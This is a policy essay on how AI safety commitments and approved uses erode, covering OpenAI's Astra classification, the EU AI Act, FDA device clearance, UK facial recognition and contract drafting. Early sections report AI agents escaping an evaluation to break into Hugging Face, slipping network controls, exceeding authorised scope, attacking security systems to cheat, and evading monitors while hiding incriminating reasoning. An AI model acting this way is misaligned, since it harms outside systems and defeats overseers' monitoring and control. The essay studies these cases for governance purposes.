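OpenAI had not decided what a Critical standard would contain when it wrote the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A critic noted this at the time in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. It had not done so by 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached that level.

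OpenAI paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls and let the rest continue. It formally classed Astra as Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), after the model built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the same post, the company judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and at first limited access to its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

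Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on what "specified" means. If OpenAI only had to decide which safeguards a Critical model needed, it arguably did so on 7 August, when it listed isolated test environments, restricted network access, encryption of the model's weights and monitoring of every Astra agent. In that case the required halt ended on the day it began. If it had to write a general standard for Critical models, as it had for High, the level below, all further development should have stopped until it finished. The wording allows the first reading, but the second fits better with OpenAI's stated expectation that it would update the framework in time.

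OpenAI also chose when to make the finding that would bind it. It announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that it was safe enough to release, so there was no public period in which Astra was classed as Critical but not yet cleared. This was partly good planning, since the framework requires work on safeguards to begin before any formal finding, and OpenAI had been treating Astra as possibly Critical for 25 days. But a company that can delay the finding until its safeguards are ready will rarely have to announce a halt.

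The evidence on the safeguards was mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. OpenAI also built tests in which a model with a very hard task could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating reasoning and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to commit sabotage. OpenAI relies on those monitors to catch a model that acts without permission. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that a model isn't shown to be reliable just because no failures have been observed.

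A careful reviewer could have approved Astra on this evidence or asked for more time. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership makes that decision, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee. Who was doing the underlying work is also disputed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains.

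### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI also accepted real delays. In July, agents running another of its unreleased models escaped a cyber evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

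Before the incident, OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which a model could use tools. Afterwards, it required monitoring for all such reinforcement learning and evaluations involving models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

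OpenAI added more restrictions in the autumn. After an agent in a training run got past network controls on 20 September, the company said it would pause all other tool-using work with its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, confirmed that the company was holding the model back. It also said that the company now believed frontier training should take place without live internet access, and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of development or use.

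OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a company can keep a limit it is free to change. OpenAI gave up a planned product because of its own test results, without waiting for an accident. But the July incident had made OpenAI more cautious, and the company hasn't shown whether it applied the same pass mark to GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier.

The pauses also show that a company's promises are a poor guide to what it will do. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said in August that its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in a 186-page report were followed. OpenAI, usually the less cautious of the two in public, did pause. The framework did not clearly require its two-week pause, and OpenAI could end it at any time.

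OpenAI has promised to add its new practices to the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the rewrite was under way and that most of the existing document dated from 2023. On 1 September, OpenAI's posts still linked to the April 2025 version, and by mid-November the company had apparently not published a replacement. Until it does, many of the stricter rules exist only in blog posts and internal procedures, which are even easier to change than the framework.

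### Whether customers must obey the terms

A developer chooses its own usage policy, which binds its customers. It can rewrite the policy at will but may still be unable to enforce it. Klyman's 2024 survey of 30 developers found that their policies varied widely in how much they covered. Anthropic's listed 69 prohibited uses, while that of Writer, a smaller company, listed 14. Twenty-six of the 30 developers explicitly prohibited misinformation. Under these policies, a developer can limit a violator's requests or ban the account. The EU AI Act requires developers to disclose their policies to regulators and to companies that build on their models, but Klyman found that it doesn't require them to enforce the policies.

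Courts may not do much to enforce these terms either. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue that a licence normally depends on the licensor owning something, and that developers probably hold no copyright in their models' outputs and perhaps none in the weights. Without copyright, a developer could sue for breach of contract, but some American courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying material that copyright doesn't protect. A contract also binds only those who agreed to it, so a competitor that never agreed to the terms can train on answers a customer posted online without breaching them.

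Henderson and Lemley also note that many developers had suspended accounts, but none had sought damages or a court order for breach of its terms. People had openly used image generators to make sexual images of others without consent, which the licences appeared to forbid, but the San Francisco City Attorney, rather than the developers, sued over this. The lack of developer lawsuits is weaker evidence about models that a developer runs itself, because the developer can cut off a customer without going to court. For a model whose weights are public, a lawsuit may be the only remedy.

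In December 2024, Microsoft sued people who had used stolen customer credentials to get around the safeguards on OpenAI models it hosted. It relied largely on computer-fraud and related statutes, and the defendants were intruders, so the case is little guide to how a court would treat paying customers who ignore the terms. Developers have also built more of their restrictions into the technology. Astra, for example, refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. These controls don't depend on copyright, but the developer can loosen them without changing any published wording, so customers may never find out.

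### The case for revising early promises

Developers reply that they wrote their first commitments before they knew much about the systems they were trying to limit. OpenAI called its own risk levels "speculative" in 2023 and described the framework as a living document. Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 as the result of more than two years of learning what worked and what didn't. The history of the Critical cyber definition supports this argument. The 2023 test was nearly impossible to meet, and a company that kept it might have been slower to restrict Astra.

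This argument justifies changes that respond to new knowledge about models or safeguards. It gives much weaker support to the three deletions. Google and Anthropic cited competition, but competition is not evidence that a weapon is acceptable or a model is safe, and both companies already had competitors when they made their promises. OpenAI learned of military projects it wanted to support, but it did not learn that military use was less dangerous than it had thought.

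Anthropic has a stronger argument about competition. If a careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, the world may end up with equally dangerous models and worse safeguards. Revising the commitment makes sense if its purpose was to lower the total risk, since a pause that hands the lead to others could fail to do that. But if the purpose was to let outsiders rely on Anthropic to stop even when stopping put it at a disadvantage, an exception for strong competition removes most of the commitment's value, because competition creates that disadvantage. Anthropic could have avoided much of the dispute by writing the condition about rivals into the policy in 2023.

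Legislators have begun to limit how freely companies can revise these documents. California's frontier AI law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They may still weaken the framework, but they must publicly justify any material change within 30 days. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. Those practices remain the easiest for OpenAI to withdraw.

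## Systems approved for one purpose and extended to others

OpenAI can rewrite its safety framework whenever its leaders choose. A company that sells hiring software in the European Union will have less freedom, because the AI Act attaches legal duties to the purpose the company declares. American regulators have approved medical devices for declared uses since 1976. In both fields, updates and new uses can take a system far from its assessed purpose, and regulators have to decide which changes need a new assessment.

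### Duties that follow the intended purpose

The AI Act's strictest rules for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. Some are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The others have an intended purpose listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it and make human oversight possible. Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets these requirements.

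A provider must determine a system's intended purpose before it goes on sale, even if nobody has used it for that purpose yet, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*. A tool sold for ranking job applicants is therefore high-risk before its first customer uses it. But an assistant sold only for drafting letters doesn't become high-risk merely because a customer could rank applicants with it.

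The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Providers of high-risk systems must consider such misuse when they manage risks. The provider of an ordinary assistant has no such duty under these rules, even if the provider can foresee misuse that would make the assistant dangerous.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The July 2026 amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, moved the start date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026)). The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

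Older systems may stay outside the high-risk rules for longer. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the rules will cover systems already in service before these dates only if their design changes significantly. An employer that buys a screening tool in November 2027 might first use it for one type of job, then for every vacancy a year later. If the design stays the same, the tool could remain outside the rules while it affects many more people.

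### Which changes need a new assessment

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system already on the market needs a new conformity assessment if it undergoes a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) applies the definition of a substantial modification to a hypothetical retailer. CERRE is a Brussels research centre, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave the project support or input. The retailer buys a system assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR staff then use the system to judge employees for promotion, feed it attendance records and add a feature that analyses video recordings. CERRE thinks this is probably a substantial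 modification.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the unchanged system for all its vacancies, retrain it each year on recent applications, or lower the score needed to make the shortlist. The vendor might replace the system's language model with a newer one. Any of these changes could affect who gets an interview, and retraining could change how accurately the system judges different groups even if everyone considers it routine maintenance. Replacing the model also raises the question of who is responsible for the change. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found that existing definitions often leave the line between a model and the system around it unclear.

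The first assessment is the reference point for all these judgements, and the provider decides how broad to make it. Having the system assessed for every kind of job takes more work at the start, but the provider or its customers can later extend the system without another review. For systems that keep learning after sale, the Act also exempts changes that the provider specified in advance and documented.

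Checking each system against a fixed reference point can still miss a change in how several systems work together. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to score the risk of surgery. The score feeds into a second system that advises on anaesthetic doses and a third that sets alarm thresholds on the ward. The first system's provider retrains it on more patients, as its approved plan allows, and its predictions for elderly patients improve. But the same score now means something different, and the other two systems may receive inputs outside the range their providers tested, so the ward alarms could get worse even though nobody has changed the alarm system.

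### An assistant that starts screening applicants

Under Article 25 of the Act, a customer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The last rule expressly includes general-purpose systems.

Suppose a company licenses a general-purpose assistant for all its staff, and over a year the human resources department gives it more and more of the hiring work.

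| Month | What the department does | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| January | Asks for a summary of each CV | Unclear |
| April | Asks for comparisons of candidates' skills and degrees | Unclear |
| July | Asks for a ranking and reads only the top 20 CVs | A high-risk use, but whether typing a request changes the system's "intended purpose" is unsettled |
| October | Builds a tool that sends every CV to the assistant and returns a shortlist | The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system |

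CERRE treats the October stage as the clear case and considers summaries and comparisons less certain. The Act has an exception for systems that only do preparatory work, which might cover a summary. The comparisons are less likely to qualify, because the exception doesn't cover profiling, which includes automatically evaluating someone's performance at work. By July, keeping a person in charge of the final choice doesn't help the company much. Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool can be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a human makes that decision. The guidelines' high-risk examples include a tool that scores and shortlists candidates (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

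It is hard to say when the company changed the assistant's purpose. Nobody altered the software between January and July; the department only typed different requests. Nobody had assessed the assistant for a particular use either, so there is no approved use to compare with July's. This is the kind of function creep that Koops described, but the legal test is whether the system was modified.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, would treat a system as high-risk if the vendor presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the vendor's advertisements showed the system sorting CVs. DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed systems and notes that many vendors openly promote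 theirs for recruitment.

Under this approach, responsibility depends on how the vendor marketed the assistant. If the vendor advertised it for recruitment, the vendor would be the provider of a high-risk system from the start, and the company would have only a deployer's duties. If the vendor had clearly excluded hiring in all its materials, the company would probably become the provider once its use amounted to a change of purpose. Until then, in January and perhaps in April, it's possible that neither would have any high-risk duties.

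A company could become a provider without noticing. In CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, a lawyer at William Fry calls these provisions a potential "massive time bomb". In the article's hypothetical example, Microsoft forbids customers to use its Copilot assistant to filter applications, but an employee does so anyway. The employer might then have to carry out a conformity assessment of software it didn't design.

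The 2026 amendments partly address this. The European Commission's *Article 25* now requires the original provider to give a new provider technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing, unless the original provider clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A vendor that excludes hiring therefore avoids the high-risk class and doesn't have to help a customer that ignores the exclusion. That is fair to the vendor, but this is when the company most needs help, because it would have to prove the assistant safe for hiring without the documents that describe how it works.

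Making the rule stricter has drawbacks too. If one request for a CV summary made a company a provider, a large share of European employers could owe a provider's full set of duties for ordinary office work. CERRE gives the similar example of university teachers who draft exam questions with an assistant and mark the answers themselves. It also points to assistants that can plan and use other software. One of these might start comparing candidates as part of a larger task, although nobody had deployed it for hiring. Article 25 is hard to apply when no person has chosen the new purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Its draft guidelines on classification, like its guidelines on general-purpose models, don't bind the courts.

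### Medical devices cleared by comparison

The United States has far more experience with step-by-step approval. Manufacturers of moderate-risk medical devices usually seek clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through its 510(k) process. The FDA has cleared or approved more than 155,000 devices since 1976, about 99% of them through this process, according to *Beyond the 510(k)*.

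The manufacturer must show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on the market, called the predicate. Under the test described in *US regulatory considerations for low field magnetic resonance imaging systems*, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technological characteristics differ, the manufacturer must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences don't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

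*Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* explains that a device cleared by comparison with an earlier one, its predicate, can serve as the predicate for the next. The reference point can therefore move with each clearance. In an invented example, a manufacturer clears software that flags bleeding on brain scans. A second product cites it as a predicate and flags blocked arteries in the brain, a third flags clots in the lungs, and a fourth flags collapsed lungs on ordinary X-rays. Each manufacturer can describe the intended use as alerting a radiologist to an urgent finding, even though the last product examines a different organ from the first and uses a different kind of image.

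The FDA reviews every device in the chain and can demand new tests, but the comparison with the predicate is only as strict as the definitions of its terms. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, reports criticism that the FDA never clearly defined "intended use" and "indications for use". Over time, the agency cleared greatly altered devices, and even novel ones, as equivalent to established predicates. A new device can also inherit a fault from its predicate, because the comparison shows only that the new device is no worse. The study cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices named a predicate that had been recalled.

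For AI, the most direct evidence comes from Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), who traced the predicates of AI-enabled devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. They recorded what the AI did at each generation and looked for recalls. More than a third of the devices had first-generation predicates without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain. Few recalls seemed to involve the AI itself. This is mildly reassuring, but a hospital may never learn that software missed a finding if its doctors missed it too.

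*The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, which examined products for intensive care, found the same pattern on a smaller scale. Of 27 devices in the United States, 24 went through the 510(k) process and three through De Novo, a route for new kinds of device. Most differed from their predicates in modest ways, such as a better algorithm or the exclusion of children. Three products had predicates intended for other conditions, parts of the body or types of image.

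These studies measure how far devices have moved from the start of their chains, not whether the devices cause harm. A long chain could end in a better device than the first, and the FDA may have required thorough tests along the way. But the studies do establish that a device's clearance is weak evidence that anyone compared it with the first device in its chain. The manufacturer also chooses which predicate to propose, and that choice shapes the review. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* notes that the predicate determines the product's classification and the information needed to show equivalence.

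### Changes approved in advance

The FDA's 510(k) process suits products that stay the same between versions. An AI developer may want to retrain its software every few months, and a new submission for each update would delay improvements. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission.

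FDA guidance, first finalised in December 2024, asks for a plan in three parts. For software that detects bleeding on brain scans, they might work as follows:

1. The manufacturer describes each change it intends to make. It might plan to retrain the software on new scans and to add scanners from a second company. A general promise to "improve performance" would be too vague.
2. It writes a protocol for carrying out and testing each change. The protocol specifies where the new data will come from, how the manufacturer will keep training and test scans apart, what score an update must reach, and how users will learn about it. The manufacturer might require the software to detect at least 92% of bleeds on each company's scanners.
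3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together, and explains how the tests will control the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application. The manufacturer runs the tests in the protocol when it later retrains the software. An update that detects 94% of bleeds can go to hospitals without another submission, and the manufacturer records the results. An update that detects 90% fails, and the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

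If the manufacturer wants the device to detect tumours as well, it needs a new review, because that would change what the device is for. It would also generally need one to weaken the 92% requirement after approval. For other changes outside the plan, the ordinary rules apply. The manufacturer must make a new submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but can document a minor change itself.

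Congress also dealt with part of the moving-baseline problem. When a device has been updated under a plan, a later device must use the version that the FDA cleared before those updates as its predicate. If the bleeding software goes through six updates, a competitor must still compare its product with the original version. This stops unreviewed updates from shifting the reference point, but the competitor's own product can become a predicate once the FDA clears it, so the longer chain of predicates continues.

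These plans are stricter than the EU's exemption for foreseen changes in one useful respect, because the FDA itself reviews the list of changes and the tests. Under the AI Act, providers of many Annex III systems, including those for hiring, assess their own conformity. Both approaches control manufacturers' changes to a product better than customers' uses of it. American doctors may generally use a device for purposes the FDA did not clear, even if the device has a change control plan.

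### Police face recognition

Police forces can extend a surveillance system without changing the software. Live face recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police want to find. To use it more widely, officers can add names to the list or put cameras in more places.

In August 2020, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled in *Bridges v South Wales Police* that the police had too much freedom to decide who could be on a facial recognition watchlist and where they could use the cameras. It was the first successful legal challenge to the technology. One watchlist category covered anyone about whom the force wanted intelligence. The judges also faulted the force's data-protection assessment and its failure to check the software properly for racial and sex bias. They didn't find the technology disproportionate in itself, so police could keep using it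 under better rules, and forces wrote new policies.

London's Metropolitan Police now creates each facial-recognition watchlist less than 24 hours before a deployment and deletes it afterwards, according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026). Shaun Thompson, whom the system had mistaken for his brother, challenged the force's policy with Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The High Court dismissed their case on 21 April 2026 and found that the revised policy constrained officers enough (Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*). But the force writes this policy itself and can change it again.

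Meanwhile, the police kept extending their use of live facial recognition. In January 2026 the Home Office, the interior ministry, announced plans to increase the number of camera vans from 10 to 50 (Computer Weekly, *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans*, 2026). On 11 February the British Transport Police began a six-month trial at railway stations, one day before a public consultation on regulating the technology closed (Computer Weekly, *British Transport Police start using live facial recognition*, 2026). The Metropolitan Police tested cameras on lampposts in Croydon for six months, and planned to use them in the West End by the end of 2026 and across London from 2027.

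The watchlists may be growing too. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly who wants the police to stop using the technology, said that nearly every list was larger than the one before it. Lists can keep growing and still pass the Bridges test at each deployment, because the court asked whether the rules limited officers' discretion and did not set a maximum number of names.

The benefit varies widely between places.

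| Deployment | Faces recorded | Arrests | Faces for each arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon, six-month pilot | Over 470,000 | Over 170 | About 2,800 |
| Hampshire and Isle of Wight, 20 deployments in a year | 406,001 | 26 | About 15,600 |
| Suffolk, three operations in August 2026 | 82,590 | 4 | About 20,600 |

Two of the four Suffolk arrests came during a deployment in which the system raised no alert, so the system may have led to only the other two. Police in Croydon reported only one false alert and a fall in crime, but crime can fall for other reasons. Good results in a busy part of London are also weak evidence for sending a van to a market town.

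The Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from live face recognition between September 2024 and September 2025. The government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of such arrests or convictions, so there is no national total to compare this with (Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*).

Police also run more than 25,000 searches a month on stored images from sources such as doorbell cameras and social media, according to the New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026). These searches attract less attention than street cameras, but when the UK's data-protection regulator audited five forces, it found weaker compliance in these searches than in live use. In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, and held him for nearly ten hours after a search wrongly linked him to a burglary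 in Milton Keynes.

### From wanted criminals to immigration

The largest change of purpose came from the Home Office, which tested live face recognition at the Welsh port of Holyhead in November 2025 and February 2026, with watchlists of 1,942 to 6,535 entries. The cameras recorded 10,264 faces and the system produced two alerts, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026). In November 2026, newspapers reported plans to use the technology for "general immigration enforcement" at transport hubs and public events. This could cover civil breaches of immigration rules as well as crimes. A Home Office spokesperson confirmed only that officials were considering further trials.

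Police had presented the technology to the public mainly as a way to find dangerous criminals. Someone who has overstayed a visa poses a different risk from a wanted murderer, so the arguments for scanning hundreds of thousands of faces to catch murderers don't automatically justify doing it to catch people who have overstayed. Two alerts at Holyhead are also very little evidence for a national programme. An official could nevertheless describe the immigration plan as the same task, since the cameras would still compare faces with a list of people the state wants to find.

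On 4 November 2026 the Home Office also announced proposals for a new law. Police deployments would have to be proportionate, and officers would need grounds to believe that wanted people might be in the area. Forces would need independent tests for bias. A new regulator could take action that might lead to a court order stopping a force that broke the rules.

This would put limits on police use into a statute that forces couldn't rewrite, which is an improvement on internal policies. How much it restricts them will depend on the wording, because officers with several thousand names on a watchlist can almost always argue that one of those people might be in central London. A coalition of 12 civil-society groups wants police to justify why they expect the particular person they seek to be at the location, and to get approval from a judge or another independent authority (Computer Weekly's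 *Civil society* (2026)). The groups would also limit live use to purposes such as threats to life, serious crimes and missing people.

In its response to a consultation that drew 13,845 submissions, the UK government rejected a limit based only on the seriousness of a crime. It said seriousness should be one factor alongside the scale of a deployment and its effect on people's rights (Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*). Many respondents wanted the technology to be used only in exceptional cases. A test with several factors can account for unusual cases, but it also lets officials justify a less serious purpose by pointing to a smaller deployment, and then expand it later.

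Legislation is also coming after much of the expansion has already happened. Lord Foster, who chairs the House of Lords justice committee, asked Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood why she had allowed the move from mobile to fixed cameras without a proper legal basis. She replied that a legal basis existed, but that consistent use across 43 forces, about 18 of which used live face recognition, needed a stronger framework (Biometric Update, *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*, 2026). When Parliament votes, it will be deciding whether to remove cameras that police already rely on, which is harder than refusing permission to install them.

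### The case for extending approved systems

People who want faster approval can point to the harm that delay causes. In CERRE's hospital, the retrained system predicted the risks of surgery better for elderly patients, and a full review would have left those patients with the worse version for longer. British police have a similar problem. Tests found that a face-recognition algorithm several years old can produce unequal results between demographic groups. A newer one did well in independent tests in December 2025, but the government plans to make it available to forces only in 2027. The delay may expose more people to avoidable errors.

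New purposes can also be valuable. Software that finds bleeding in the brain may also help find clots, and an assistant that summarises CVs might flag a qualified applicant whom a tired recruiter would have missed. If a regulator required a full assessment of each new purpose, fewer would be tried, and small companies would struggle most with the cost.

This argument is strongest for a better version of the same tool, because the original tests still measure the right thing. A regulator can run a new algorithm for finding wanted people on the same test images as the old one and compare the error rates. Those tests can't show whether police should also search for people who have overstayed a visa, a question that would remain open even if the system were perfectly accurate. Approving that new use quickly as an update would save time by skipping the most important decision, which is whether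 to allow it at all.

A new use can be reviewed without repeating the whole original review. EU guidance on product rules lets a manufacturer reuse earlier tests for every aspect of a product that a modification doesn't affect. The company whose assistant had gradually come to rank applicants could therefore reuse any evidence it had on security and reliability, and focus on testing whether the rankings were fair.

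## Drafting limits that are harder to erode

The company whose assistant gradually came to rank job applicants never reached a clear point at which it had to ask permission. Better wording can create that point, but each drafting choice that does so has a drawback, usually that it causes delay or wrongly blocks useful work.

### How states get past red lines

Governments face a similar drafting problem when they warn a rival not to cross a line. The political scientist Dan Altman studied how states take territory without starting a war. His central concept is the fait accompli, which *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman, 2018) defines as "imposing a limited gain without permission" in the hope that the other side will give way. He compares it to a thief who grabs a wallet and bets that the victim won't attack him to get it back. The agency with the translation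 model would do something similar if it began ranking people and told the seller afterwards.

A state can also apply what Altman calls imposed pressure, by creating a new situation that harms the other side. South Asian Voices' *Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics*, a review of his 2018 article "Advancing without Attacking", explains that a state can make such gains in two ways without openly crossing a red line. It can outflank the line by doing something the line doesn't cover, or act in a grey area, where it is unclear whether the line has been crossed. Chinese companies outflanked the limits on buying chips by renting them abroad. The agency's ranking was in a grey area because it could pass as language work.

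*Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) found that two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted a grey area, such as an island between two countries or an ambiguous stretch of border. Altman concludes that grey areas make it easier to take territory without provoking a war. The two-thirds figure isn't enough to show this, since much disputed territory may be ambiguous to begin with. Land grabs are also usually single seizures, so they are better evidence about gaps in a line than about slow erosion.

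FPRI's *Persistent Problems with the Gray Zone and an Old Way Forward* (2019) compares two borders. The border at Doklam, near the meeting point of China, India and Bhutan, suits salami tactics because it is poorly marked and the parties disagree about where it runs. The Demilitarized Zone in Korea doesn't, because it is a clear line. But the Korean border is also the most heavily guarded in the world, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a clear line from that of the soldiers.

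For a limit on AI access, this work suggests four questions:

- Is the line in an arbitrary place, so that a small crossing looks harmless?
- Is the wording vague enough to leave a grey area?
- Can a party reach the same result by a route the limit doesn't cover?
- Could a party cross the line without anyone noticing?

Better drafting helps with the first three, while the fourth needs monitoring.

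A clearly worded limit still needs a credible response. Altman warns that a clear declared policy "is no panacea" and often prefers tripwires, such as the Western troops stationed in West Berlin. Altman and Powers (2022) add in *When Redlines Fail* that an adversary can simply ignore a red line, though they don't think governments should abandon red lines. At Kargil in 1999, by contrast, Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory without overt force, and India used force as soon as it detected them. South Asian Voices therefore counts Kargil as a failed case of the strategy Altman describes. This is another reason for a seller to prefer small penalties that it would actually impose.

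### Restricting claimed scope

When an agreement grants broad permission, a ban on specific conduct stops a party from gradually expanding its use to include that conduct. For example, the clause "The Agency may not use the Model to rank people" applies even if the agency had no plans to rank anyone when it signed.

A ban on unlawful use is much weaker. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, a post by a former CIA lawyer, argues that a customer doesn't breach a "lawful purposes" clause by doing something that is only arguably illegal. Courts have decided few national-security cases, so little in that field is clearly illegal. The lawyer's example is building an AI profile of every undocumented immigrant in the United States from commercial databases and drone footage. It is uncertain whether the Constitution would forbid this, and the uncertainty would favour the government in a contract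 dispute.

A limit that names the banned conduct still doesn't protect people its wording leaves out. OpenAI's Pentagon contract bans domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", which the lawyer reads as excluding undocumented immigrants and foreigners on temporary visits. "Anyone in the United States" would have covered both groups.

The main drawback is that the drafter has to predict which uses will be harmful. A ban may also outlast the reason for it. For example, a permanent ban on autonomous weapons might no longer be justified if models became reliable enough. And a customer that values flexibility may refuse to sign, as the Pentagon did.

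### Fixing the reference point

A date or number stops the baseline from moving. The contract can refer to "the tasks described in Annex A, signed on 1 March 2026" instead of "the unit's usual tasks". The parties can also hold a customer to today's law by attaching its text and stating that later changes don't loosen the contract.

A rule's effect can grow even when its wording stays the same. Swedish legislators justified access to phone metadata by calling it much less sensitive than the content of calls, and according to Verfassungsblog, they reused this analysis almost word for word from the 1960s onward. At first, metadata meant the numbers people dialled from a landline, but the term later also covered a mobile phone's location from minute to minute, which revealed far more about each person. Wording such as "numbers dialled, without location" would have kept this more sensitive data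 out of the category.

A fixed reference point also preserves mistakes. If Annex A omits court transcripts, the agency has to reopen the contract to translate them. A number may also seem more objective than it is and draw attention away from the limit's purpose. Lebovic (2016) argues in *Red Lines and Green Lights* that American policy on Iran suffered from a preference for tangible indicators, much as Cold War debates had focused on the nuclear balance and treaty loopholes and neglected what the Soviet government wanted. An official who watches only the number of chips sold to a country could similarly miss a change in how their owners use them.

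### Counting steps and parties together

A clause that counts steps cumulatively needs a starting date and a definition of whose steps count. Suppose a contract lets an agency process 10,000 names a month. If the cap applies to each office, five offices could process 50,000. To prevent this, the drafter can write "10,000 names a month in total, including names processed by the Agency's offices, its contractors and anyone acting with them".

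American banking law has used this method for decades. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and they add together a person's transactions from the same day. Someone could stay under the daily threshold by depositing $9,000 every Monday, so the law also makes it a crime to split deposits to avoid a report. This rule has hurt people who did nothing else wrong. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported in 2017 that most of the seizures it had examined under this law involved money from legal sources. A shopkeeper may have an innocent reason for depositing $9,000 at a time, such as an insurance policy that doesn't cover more.

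Counting across parties has the same drawbacks as the EU's one-third rule for modified models. Companies need to know what others did before them, and the burden falls on whoever crosses the limit. A drafter can reduce both problems by requiring everyone in the chain to report their additions, and by requiring approval, but no penalty, when someone exceeds the total.

### Successors and equivalents

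A limit on one named model stops being effective when the developer releases the next one, as the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models showed. A clause on successors prevents this by covering "the Model, any later version and any other system that the Seller supplies for similar tasks".

A clause that covers a model's successors should extend restrictions to them, but not permissions. If an agency may use "the Model and its successors" to write summaries, its permission grows with every release, and a future model might draw conclusions about people that today's can't. It is safer to extend any ban to new versions automatically and require a new approval before the agency uses a new version for an approved task. The agency may stay on a less accurate model while it waits, but a list of tests agreed in advance can shorten the wait, as change control plans do for medical devices.

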